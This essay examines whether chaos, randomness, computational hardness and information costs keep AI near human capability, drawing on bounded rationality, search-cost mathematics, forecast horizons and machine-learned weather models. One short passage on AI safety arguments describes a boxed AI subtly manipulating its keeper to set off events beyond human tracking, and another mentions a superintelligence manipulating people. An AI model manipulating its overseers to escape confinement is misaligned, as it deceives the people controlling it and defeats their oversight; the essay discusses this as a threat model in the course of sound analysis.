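# Whether the cost of information and computing keeps artificial intelligence near human level

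## The argument and what it claims

Some authors doubt a common assumption in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI): that a machine far more intelligent than any person would also be far more powerful. They argue that extra intelligence would not help a machine much, because events are partly random, the hardest problems need more processing power than anyone can have, and knowledge of the world is slow and costly to collect. The strongest form of the argument is that machines will end up about as capable as people, however fast their processors become.

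A week before an election, for example, a good human forecaster might use polls, earlier election results and some economic figures to give one candidate a 60 per cent chance of winning. A machine that thinks a million times faster has the same polls. It may weigh them somewhat better, for instance by correcting for a pollster who usually leans towards one party. But some voters are still undecided and a scandal may break on the last day, and more thought about old polls won't settle either matter. The machine could commission a new poll, but a person could do the same for the same fee, and both would wait the same few days for the answers.

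The argument developed largely as a reply to the idea of a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence starts to grow rapidly beyond ours. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, traces that idea to several thinkers, including I. J. Good. In 1965 Good reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The idea has an older background in the work of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and could analyse all of it, so that nothing would be uncertain to it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue against Laplace's picture because a world that predictable would reward intelligence almost without limit, and they think ours is much less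 predictable.

### The argument in six steps

The pieces come from several authors. Put together, they run as follows.

1. An agent's capability rests on predicting what will happen and planning accordingly.
2. Randomness and chaos limit how well any agent can predict.
3. Hard problems outrun any amount of processing power.
4. Information about the world is dispersed and costly to collect.
5. People already perform close to the ceilings that result.
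6. So machines will be little or no more capable than people.

Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, a paper for an AI conference, builds premise 1 into the meaning of the word "intelligence". Guinn says that one agent is more intelligent than another if it predicts the future better, foresees better how its own actions would change things, and more often picks the actions that lead to its goals. This is a reasonable definition, but much depends on it, because it gives no weight to memory or processor speed in themselves. A machine that performs a billion times as many operations as a brain is more intelligent only so far as its predictions and plans are better. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, offers a more cautious version of the premise, conjecturing that part of getting better at anything is getting better at predicting it.

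Premise 1 is weakest for work that has little to do with predicting events, such as proving theorems. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what happens later. "Planning" could be stretched to include the search for a proof, but randomness and chaos would not be obstacles to that work, and the only obstacle left from the list would be the size of the search.

Premises 2 to 4 describe different kinds of obstacles. Chaos limits weather forecasting, because small errors in today's measurements grow exponentially until the forecast is worthless. The explosion of possibilities limits planning, because a list of everything that might go wrong with a project, with every remedy and its side effects, would never end. The cost of information limits drug development, because companies can only find out whether a drug works in patients by giving it to patients and waiting.

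These obstacles also differ in how firm they are. Heninger and Johnson point out that quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and that chaos can amplify it into large, visible motions. No amount of spending can remove that uncertainty. The difficulty of computational problems is a weaker obstacle. As Walsh notes, results about it mostly concern the worst case, and much of AI consists of heuristics, methods that usually find a good answer without guaranteeing the best one (though Walsh adds that heuristics have limits too). The cost of information is the weakest obstacle, because it makes learning slow and expensive but not impossible, and an agent with more money or patience can still get the information.

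### Capability, ceiling and headroom

Three terms help distinguish the steps of the argument. Capability is how well an agent achieves results in the world, not how much it computes. The ceiling of a task is the best performance any agent could reach on it, however intelligent. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the ceiling.

Heninger and Johnson explain that a task can lack headroom for two opposite reasons. It may be too easy, like noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), in which a child can learn never to lose and a superintelligence would draw every game against that child. Or it may be too hard for anyone, like predicting the toss of a fair coin. No agent can expect to be right more than half the time, and anyone can do that well by guessing. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives the similar example of Candy Land,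 a children's board game that involves no skill, so nobody can be better at it than anybody else.

Chess left a lot of room for improvement over human play, and programs now play far better than the best humans. Most tasks people care about probably leave less room than chess but more than predicting a coin toss, and the dispute is about how much.

Suppose, for illustration, that chance prevents any forecaster, however intelligent, from calling more than 80 out of 100 close elections correctly. If the best human forecasters call 78, a superintelligence could call at most two more, which would be of little use to someone who only wanted to know who will win. If the best human forecasters call 60, it could call up to twenty more. The demonstration that the limit is 80 would be the same in both cases, because it contains no information about how well people forecast.

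The human side of the subtraction depends on whom AI is compared with. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known recent statement of the case for low headroom, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with trained people, particularly people in teams with simple automated tools. This comparison is fair as long as the tools stay simple. But according to the critical reply *ai is not normal technology* (2026), elsewhere in the essay they treat people and their AI as a single unit. The reply objects that every improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the people. By that measure, machines could never pull ahead of people, for reasons unrelated to chaos or the price of data.

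### Where the comparison with people comes in

Randomness, hard problems and the cost of information limit every agent, and authors who invoke these limits often say so. Guinn remarks that the limit on local weather forecasts would hold for all intelligent beings, and ends the paper with the words "No matter how smart you are." But we can't infer from a universal limit how close anyone is to it. The comparison between machines and people therefore rests entirely on premise 5, the claim that people are already close to the limit.

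Narayanan and Kapoor write that many areas have a high "irreducible error", meaning error caused by inherent randomness, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, quotes this passage to dispute it. The group agrees that such error exists but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It compares the inference to watching the fastest human sprinter and concluding that nothing in the universe can go faster.

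The comparison is a little unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor restrict the claim to certain kinds of task and name chess as an exception, but it does show what is missing. Walsh is more even-handed and finds no reason to suppose either that human intelligence is at or near a fundamental limit or that such limits lie far beyond us. That seems the right starting assumption when there is no evidence about a particular task.

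If many skilled people have worked at something for years, with good reason to improve, and have stopped improving, their plateau may be evidence that nothing better is possible. But a human limit and a limit on all agents look the same to the people who have reached them. *ai is not normal technology* gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins. By its figures, human methods levelled off at around 40 per cent accuracy and AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, reached about 90, so the human plateau was far below what was possible.

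Better evidence would derive the ceiling from theory and then measure people against it. Guinn attempts something like this for a simple chaotic equation. The finest measurement that physics allows would make the forecast last roughly three times as long as a measurement accurate to the width of an atom would. That is a small gain for such an enormous increase in precision, but it is still hard to reconcile with the claim that machines would be barely better than people. Few real tasks are simple enough for anyone to repeat this analysis.

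Headroom also varies by task, so premise 5 has to hold for most of the tasks that matter before it can support a conclusion about machines in general. Some critics accept Narayanan and Kapoor's main example, forecasting, but disagree with them about other tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as unusual and expect AI to far outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks. AGI Friday agrees that forecasting has little headroom, at least for the AI of the next few years, but holds that forecasting is the exception and that AI will eventually be far better than people at most things.

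### Three conclusions of rising strength

Readers of this literature can easily take support for a modest conclusion as support for a bold one. At least three are in circulation.

The weakest claim is that no agent is omniscient. It needs only the premise about randomness and chaos, and is hard to reject. Heninger and Johnson defend it for a superintelligence with any amount of computing power and memory, limited only by the laws of physics. One practical consequence they draw is that such a machine might find people harder to manipulate if human behaviour is partly chaotic. They also say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to outperform people.

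A stronger conclusion is that returns to intelligence diminish, so each further unit of thinking or knowledge adds less than the one before. Heninger and Johnson accept this for chaotic systems. Walsh and Benthall use versions of it to argue against an intelligence explosion, but neither concludes that machines will stay at human level. Walsh predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, and denied only that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. Benthall argues that an agent cannot keep improving its predictions indefinitely by rewriting its own code, because at some point it needs new data from outside. He concedes that this is "not a decisive argument" against an explosion.

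Diminishing returns to processing power mean that each addition raises skill by less than the last, but human ability could fall anywhere on that curve. Suppose that every doubling of processing power adds one point of skill at some task. A machine with a million times the power of another then leads it by about twenty points. Whether that lead is large depends on how many points separate a beginner from a world champion. If they are five points apart, the machine's lead is four times that gap.

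The boldest conclusion is that machines will stay at about the human level. Guinn comes closest to holding it in general, writing that the capabilities of superintelligent machines may be "minimally, if at all, greater" than ours, but also allows that small advantages can matter a good deal. Narayanan and Kapoor hold it for forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and for persuading people to act against their own interest. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, extends it to many practical decisions about societies, markets and ecosystems, where highly capable AI "may not substantially outperform human experts", but grants that more computing power greatly improves theorem proving, coding and chess. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts the limits to prediction but concludes that AI could still substantially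 improve on human intelligence, and perhaps even master fields that are now too hard for people.

The boldest conclusion is already false if it is meant to cover every task. Machines have passed the best people at chess and at predicting protein structures, and by mid-2026 at much of mathematics and programming. The version restricted to open-ended dealings with people, institutions and events is still in dispute. It still matters because a good deal of power in the world comes from handling these well.

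Forecasting is the argument's most closely watched test. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best AI systems level with superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* questioned whether those systems forecast independently or largely copy market prices. Even if the result holds, parity would be expected if people and machines had both reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, but it would also occur briefly if machines were overtaking people.

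## Deciding well when looking and thinking are costly

The premises about processing power and costly information draw on older work on bounded rationality, which means choosing well when information, time and thinking are limited or costly. Economists and psychologists developed the idea to describe people and firms. Computer scientists later turned it into a theory of how any limited agent should decide, which is much more precise than most of the arguments about AI based on it.

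### Simon and the all-knowing chooser

The ideal chooser of economic theory, "economic man", knows nearly everything relevant about the options, has a settled ranking of every possible outcome, and can calculate which option leads to the highest-ranked one. Herbert Simon, who worked on both economics and early AI, objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people facing a choice of any complexity perform these calculations, or that they could.

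Simon used chess to show the size of the problem. From a position in the middle of a game, eight further moves by each player allow about 10^24 legal continuations. Simon took two such positions and looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, checking the opponent's possible replies to it. He examined fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

A player who works this way looks for a good move, not necessarily the best one. Simon soon named this method satisficing. The chooser decides what counts as good enough (the "aspiration level"), examines the options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches that level. Someone selling a house in the 1950s might settle on $15,000 and accept the first offer of at least that much. Simon answered the objection that a rational seller should care about the difference between $16,000 and $25,000 by pointing out that offers may arrive one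 after another, so the seller has to accept or refuse the first before seeing the second. The aspiration level also rises when good options turn up easily and falls when they don't, so a seller who asks too much eventually lowers the price and finds a buyer.

### Irrationality, budgets and the best program

Satisficing can lead to choices that look silly. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes a traveller who wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. The traveller passes up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and books a barely adequate one for almost $150. Taken alone, that choice is a mistake, as the traveller would probably admit. But the rule behind it saved an evening of comparing hotels, and over many trips it may do better than comparing everything, once we count the time.

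This doesn't excuse every error. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many clever people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Thorstad holds that the answer and the reasoning behind it are irrational, even if the general habit of trusting quick reasoning is sensible. That seems right, and it leaves room for improvement. People miss the error because careful checking is tiring, and an agent that could check with little effort would have no reason to miss it.

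Many economists treat bounded rationality as ordinary optimisation with one more cost included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* associates this reading with George Stigler's work of 1961, in which a shopper keeps visiting shops for as long as the expected saving exceeds the cost of another trip. Stigler counts the cost of each trip but not the effort of deciding whether to make it. Simon had already shown how much such a decision can require. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon derived the house-seller's best acceptance price for each day, then noted that to calculate it the seller would have to know virtually the whole probability distribution of offers on all the later days. A seller who lacks that knowledge starts with a high price, watches what comes in and adjusts, "without ever making probability calculations".

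*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), by the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, brings the time spent thinking back into account by applying the standard of optimality to programs instead of actions. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant. No real machine can do this outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time, and a chess program that finds the right move is useless if it takes 10^50 times too long. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program l that maximises V(l, M, E), its expected performance in the environment E, including delays for thinking, among all the programs that its machine M can run. Some program always meets this standard, because it only has to do at least as well as the others that the same machine could run. Russell and Subramanian call the standard "machine-dependent", which is its most important feature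 for comparing people with machines.

We can see why by adapting one of their examples. A machine has three procedures for making a decision. The first takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. If the deadline is 4 seconds, only the first procedure finishes in time, so the best program scores 0.2. On a machine twice as fast, the third procedure takes 3.5 seconds, so the best program scores 0.7. Both machines are bounded-optimal and neither is perfectly rational, but the faster one scores three and a half times as high.

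### Human minds, and the cost of deciding how to decide

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies the same standard to the human mind. A researcher starts with the problem that a mental ability has to solve, guesses which operations the brain can perform and what each costs, and works out which method best trades accuracy against those costs. The researcher then compares that method with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. Some apparent biases look sensible under this analysis. For instance, Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the best available strategy for certain problems in which information is costly.

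But when people have to judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they gather more evidence than would maximise their rewards. Researchers can also often improve a model's fit by revising its assumed costs after seeing the data, which weakens a good fit as evidence that people think as well as they can. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and offer the approach as a way of generating models.

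If thinking takes effort, though, so does deciding how much to think. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Lipman (1991) imagines an agent with two options. One pays $100. The other pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, so it has all the relevant information about the world, but it would have to do a calculation to find out whether the number is prime. It must decide whether the calculation is worth doing. It may not know how hard the calculation would be, so it could first buy a book of algorithms, but then it must decide whether the book is worth the money. Each decision can require another about how to make it, with no obvious place to stop. Theorists call this the regress problem.

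Computer scientists have a rule for a single level. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), which applies the rule to current AI models, defines the value of a computation as its expected benefit minus its cost, usually in time or energy. The agent should do the computation with the highest value, and when none has a positive value, it should stop thinking and act. But estimating those values also takes computation, and can be hard. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three such problems are computationally hard, including how an agent should divide its deliberation among the actions it is choosing between.

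Lipman's solution is mathematical. If the theorist keeps adding levels (possibly more than an ordinary infinite sequence of them), the set of options eventually stops growing, and it is then consistent to assume that the agent picks whatever looks best to it. Only the theorist has to work through the levels. Thorstad reasonably doubts that such towers of decisions have much to do with the problems limited agents really face. A more practical answer is to settle in advance how the agent will decide. Russell and Subramanian have the designer choose the program, so the machine doesn't use up time choosing it. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have mostly done the same for people, who usually have a decent rule available before they face a decision.

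The regress is a difficulty for the theory, but every agent faces it in the same form, and it does not determine how much useful thinking an agent does before having to stop.

### A search with a price on every look

Suppose someone is collecting offers for a used car, with no deadline. Each offer is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and each new offer costs an amount c to obtain. When should the seller stop?

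The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Suppose a seller's best offer so far is 0.6. The next offer has a 40 per cent chance of beating it, and one that does will on average lie halfway between 0.6 and 1, an improvement of 0.2. The next look is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If each look costs 0.02, the seller should carry on. With an offer of 0.8 in hand, the next look is worth 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, the same as its cost, and with any better offer it is worth less than it costs.

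In general, when the seller holds an offer of r, the chance of an improvement is 1 − r and its average size is (1 − r)/2. The best rule is to stop at the first offer above the r that satisfies

(1 − r)²/2 = c, which gives r = 1 − √(2c).

It is enough to consider one look at a time, because the odds never change and the best offer in hand never gets worse. If another look isn't worth its price now, it won't be later. (The formula holds for costs up to 0.5. Above that, even the first look costs more than the average offer.)

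The seller's expected net payoff is also r. The accepted offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between r and 1, so it averages (1 + r)/2. A fraction 1 − r of all offers is good enough, so the search takes 1/(1 − r) looks on average. Those looks cost c/(1 − r) in total, which equals (1 − r)/2, and subtracting this from the average accepted offer leaves r. Simon found the same equality for the house-seller, whose best acceptance price on any day equals what they can expect to get by refusing and continuing. *13.5 Search*, a chapter of an economics textbook, derives the matching rule for a buyer. If prices are spread evenly between a and b, the buyer should accept any price below a + √(2c(b − a)).

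| Cost of a look | Stop at offers above | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Total spent on looking | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Lowering the cost of a look, c, always raises the seller's expected payoff, r. But cutting c a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 0.0002, raises the payoff only from 0.80 to 0.98, an increase of less than a quarter. Even if looks were free, the payoff could rise by no more than a quarter, because nobody will offer more than 1. The payoff falls short of 1 by √(2c), so making the shortfall ten times smaller requires making c a hundred times smaller.

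The gain from a lower search cost depends heavily on the cap on offers. If offers averaged 1 but had no upper limit, with large ones exponentially rarer than small ones, the same reasoning would give a payoff of ln(1/c), and the same hundredfold saving would raise it from about 3.9 to about 8.5. The gain also depends on the starting cost. In the original example, a seller who pays 0.32 for each look nets only 0.20, and at a hundredth of that cost would net 0.92, more than four times as much. For a seller who already pays only 0.0002, the same hundredfold saving would raise the payoff from 0.98 to 0.998.

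### From a limit for everyone to the same limit for everyone

Anyone who pays for each look expects to end up with less than 1, including both the seller who nets 0.80 and the seller who nets 0.98. So the fact that every agent is bounded doesn't imply that every agent has the same bound.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon pointed out that calculating the best chess move exactly would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Neither grandmasters nor the programs that now beat them can do this.

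The inference needs an extra premise, and either of two would be enough. One is that people and machines face the same costs. The other, which repeats premise 5, is that people are already so near the ceiling that lower costs would gain them almost nothing, like the seller who goes from 0.98 to 0.998.

Evidence that people use their minds well doesn't show that machines can't do much better. Lieder and Griffiths cite findings of near-optimal human performance in perception and the control of movement, but the optimum in their theory is the best mind that a human brain could run. Even if people turned out to be perfectly resource-rational in all their judgements, it would follow only that nobody could do better with that brain. A different machine would have a different optimum. From the start, Simon called the question of how a limited organism should behave "distinct from the question of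 how its capabilities could be increased".

The premise of equal costs is more plausible, because some costs are external to the agent. Suppose that the 0.02 the car seller pays for each look consists of a 0.005 fee for obtaining the offer and 0.015 for the seller's time assessing it. A machine that assesses offers for nothing still pays the fee. It nets 0.90, compared with the person's 0.80, but no increase in its processing speed will raise that to 0.98. The premise is closest to the truth where most of the cost is external, as in drug trials, or when an agent has to ask the many people who each hold a piece of local knowledge. It is false where nearly all the cost is thinking, as in checking a long calculation.

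## Chaos, randomness and how far ahead anyone can predict

Premise 2 is that randomness and chaos limit how far ahead any agent can predict, however well it thinks. A car seller can always pay for another offer, but nobody can buy the knowledge that this premise concerns. Weather forecasting is the best test of the premise, because scientists have been estimating its limit for sixty years and machine-learned models have recently improved the forecasts.

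### Three reasons why forecasts fail

Some events are inherently random. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, nothing about a radioactive atom today determines when it will decay, so even a perfect forecaster could only give the odds.

A chaotic system may follow fixed rules, but small errors about its present state grow exponentially with time. Two pinballs that start in almost the same position will soon be in different parts of the table. Someone who knew a ball's starting position exactly could in principle calculate its path, but nobody can measure that position exactly.

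A forecaster may also have a poor model, one whose rules for predicting the future from the present are wrong or incomplete. A weather program that handles clouds crudely will make errors even if it starts with perfect measurements of this morning's weather.

More intelligence can improve a poor model but can't reduce true randomness. It helps with chaos only by making the starting measurements or the calculations more accurate. In practice, forecasts fail from a mix of these causes. Heninger and Johnson list many sources of small errors, including instruments with finite precision, rounding in the computer, outside disturbances and quantum effects, and chaos magnifies them all. A forecaster can't tell from a failed forecast which cause was to blame, and one who mistakes a poor model for chaos will set the limit on prediction too low.

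### The forecast horizon

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of a chaotic system is off by a small amount δ₀. After a time t the error has grown to roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Let Δ be the largest error at which the forecast is still useful. The forecast horizon T is the time the error takes to reach Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λT) = Δ and solving for T gives

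T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Measuring k times more accurately divides δ₀ by k, which adds (ln k)/λ to the horizon. Accuracy must therefore improve exponentially for the horizon to grow linearly. If a tenfold improvement adds four days, for example, each further four days requires another tenfold improvement.

Guinn's experiments in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* follow this formula closely. One of them repeatedly squares the current value of x and subtracts 1.9. Starting from 0.5, x goes to −1.65, then to 0.8225, and never settles into a repeating pattern. Guinn treated x as a position in metres and shifted the starting point by one angstrom (10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom). The prediction took 49 steps to be wrong by more than 50 per cent. With a starting error a million times smaller, it took 74.

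A millionfold increase in precision therefore added 25 steps, which implies that λ is ln(10^6)/25, or about 0.55, so errors grow about 1.7 times per step. With the same λ, the formula predicts a gain of about 3.1 times from measuring to the Planck length (1.6 × 10^-35 metres), the finest measurement that physics allows. Guinn found a gain of 3.14 times.

Guinn also simulated three bodies moving under one another's gravity. Reducing the error from one angstrom to 10^-35 metres lengthened the prediction horizon from 1,865 seconds to 10,394 seconds, a factor of 5.6.

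These ratios depend on how precisely we assume people can already measure. Guinn starts from an angstrom, a precision human technology can reach only in certain cases. If people could measure x only to the nearest millimetre, their horizon would be about 20 steps, and precision at the Planck length would extend it nearly eightfold. People know very few of the things they care about to within the width of an atom, so "three times further" is not a general estimate of what better measurement could add. The more general result is that each further step requires the same proportional improvement in precision.

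In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. By the same arithmetic, a player who knew the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre could no longer predict its path after three or four bounces.

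### Chaos in people

Heninger and Johnson conclude that "intelligence becomes much less useful" in dealing with chaotic systems, and they are most interested in whether this applies to human beings.

*Chaos in Humans* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, which published Heninger and Johnson's investigation, separates two versions of the claim. The strong version, that people's behaviour is unpredictable in the long run, is clearly false, since we can predict some things far in advance, such as that nearly everyone who is awake now will have slept by the end of the week. The weak version is that some of what happens in the brain is chaotic, and that this makes some behaviour unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically in some circumstances and non-chaotically in others. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale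 uncertainty enough to affect people's actions, or whether some less chaotic level in between prevents this. Heninger and Johnson think some important behaviour is probably inherently unpredictable, but they present this as a judgement, not a proof.

Even copying a person's brain into a computer might not be enough to predict that person, because a simulation has to leave out detail below some scale, and that detail may matter. If neurons amplify small differences, the simulation has to model proteins, and if proteins amplify them too, it may have to model atoms. Heninger and Johnson make this point about copying a brain to build AI, but it applies equally to copying one to predict what the person will do.

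The argument works best against stories in which an AI plans a long chain of events. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice with the next person, starting a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow. If several links in the chain are chaotic, the AI's prediction errors grow at each of them, and it could not plan the outcome however much it thought inside the box.

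### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Heninger and Johnson's main example is the weather, where they say simulations become useless after about ten days. The best-known estimate of the limit is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that estimate to a 1966 report that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. But steady doubling doesn't set a fixed limit, because by the horizon formula each halving of the starting error would add another five days.

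Showing that prediction has a fixed limit takes a further argument, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave in 1969. Errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as gusts, grow much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread into the large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that perfect knowledge of all features more than 1,000 kilometres across gives a week of useful forecasts. Measuring features down to half that size adds three and a half days, and each further halving adds half as much time as the last. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, which never exceeds 14 days, however fine the measurements become. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger kind of unpredictability.

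Lorenz later acknowledged that his model left out important atmospheric processes, and fuller models give somewhat longer estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted. One study that Vonich and Hakim review found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Others put the limit at 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Estimates from physics-based models therefore generally fall between two and three weeks.

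### Better models or better data

Machine-learned weather models have made large gains within that limit. Google DeepMind published a paper on its hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. The company's announcement, *WeatherNext* (2026), reports that for storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind pattern were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the pace of the previous twenty years, that improvement would have taken about a decade.

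The gain over human forecasters is harder to measure, because they consult these models too. The US National Hurricane Center found that its official forecasts of storm tracks in 2025 generally beat most individual models and blends of models, though Google DeepMind's model was slightly better at short range. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures on forecasts of storm strength up to 6 September 2026. In those figures, DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official forecasts, and a method that blends several models was the most accurate.

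Most of the extra day seems to come from a better model. Google DeepMind credits the training, the design of the network and the way it handles coarse data, and mentions no new instruments. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of past atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI models persistently underestimate the strength of cyclones. Some error evidently still comes from the models, because chaos would not push forecasts in the same direction every time.

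But the training data required decades of observations from around the world, which scientists combined with physics-based models to reconstruct the past state of the whole atmosphere. A machine with only its own processing power could not have produced the data.

Current neural networks forecast the weather using about 40 years of past records. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the archive for a day that closely resembled today and see what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general patterns of how weather changes, and can apply what happened in one region to another. The estimate looked like a limit on all methods of forecasting from past data, but it was correct, at best,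 only for searching the archive.

The models' success at coarse resolution is also surprising. Google DeepMind, whose model uses data on a 28-kilometre grid, calls the reason for its accuracy an open question. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that AI weather models in general succeed because coarse data leave out the small, fast features through which errors grow, while the network still learns their average effect on the large ones. They tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than networks given the full data. Errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in the coarse model than in the true system.

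They found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, a widely used AI weather model. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves forward one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days, and its errors grew in a way that resembled the butterfly effect. Ignoring detail can therefore extend the range of a forecast, at least for large-scale weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also point out that current AI models struggle with extreme events that have no precedent in the data.

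### Has anyone broken the limit?

Vonich and Hakim tried to test the two-week limit directly. They used GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model, to forecast weather that had already happened, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they repeatedly compared the forecast with the actual weather and adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error. The adjustments were typically about as large as the usual errors in data on starting conditions. On average, the adjustments cut the squared error at ten days by 86 per cent. In 61 cases they ran with higher numerical precision, the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

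Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because the method requires knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that some starting conditions let a model follow the real atmosphere for about a month. They argue that no such starting conditions should exist if small errors wiped out all useful information within two weeks.

Another possible explanation is that the procedure, with millions of numbers to adjust, found starting conditions that cancel GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

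A later paper by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, strengthens the doubt. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself for each forecast. The correction had about 0.25% as many adjustable numbers as the model, but it reduced the ten-day error about as much as adjusting the starting conditions had. So we can't tell from a close match to the known weather whether the error came from the data or the model.

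Vonich and Hakim next used Pangu-Weather as a check, accepting a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. The accepted changes alone cut the error by 31 per cent in GraphCast and 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather. Without this check, the figures were 79 and 14 per cent. This suggests that better knowledge of the starting state would help, but much less than the original experiment implied. Even the figures obtained with this check may be too high, since the two models could share some errors. Vonich and Hakim now say that they are less certain the 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit, because they cannot tell where real tracking of the atmosphere ends and overfitting (fitting the accidents of a particular case) begins.

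The two-week limit has therefore been neither refuted nor confirmed. The hurricane results are more informative about premise 5. The atmosphere was just as chaotic after the new model as before it, but three-day forecasts had room to improve by at least a day of lead time, which expert forecasters and their physics-based models had not achieved. Nobody has yet shown a comparable gain at three weeks in forecasts made in advance.

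### Predicting the odds

The statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even if its details are not. In Guinn's simple rule, a forecaster can know from a very rough measurement that x will always stay between −2 and 2. Similarly, anyone with the records can work out how often it rains in London in a given month, although nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next year.

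AI has made progress here too. Google DeepMind now runs 1,000 versions of each cyclone forecast to estimate the odds of dangerous winds at each place as well as the most likely path. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) describes a model trained to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather, two weeks to two months ahead. The model roughly matched the leading physics-based system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and beat it on several measures in weeks five and six. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 10,000 years of weather simulated by another AI model. Its long-range forecasts improved as the simulated record grew, so more computing added some skill without more observations.

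Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at predicting statistics, but they point out that the statistics of some chaotic systems also change unpredictably, and that others settle into different patterns depending on how they start. In these cases, past frequencies are a poor guide to the future. Odds are also enough only for some purposes. An insurer can set its prices from the frequency of storms, but a town deciding whether to evacuate needs to know what a particular storm will do.

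### Measuring again

The horizon formula describes an agent that measures only once, but most agents can measure again. To follow x in Guinn's rule for 50 more steps from a single measurement, an agent would need that measurement to be about a trillion times finer. If it can measure at every step, each new measurement only has to offset one step's growth in the error, a factor of about 1.7. That takes about 0.8 bits of information, less than the answer to one yes-or-no question. The total over 50 steps is still about 40 bits, but the agent only has to collect a little at each step.

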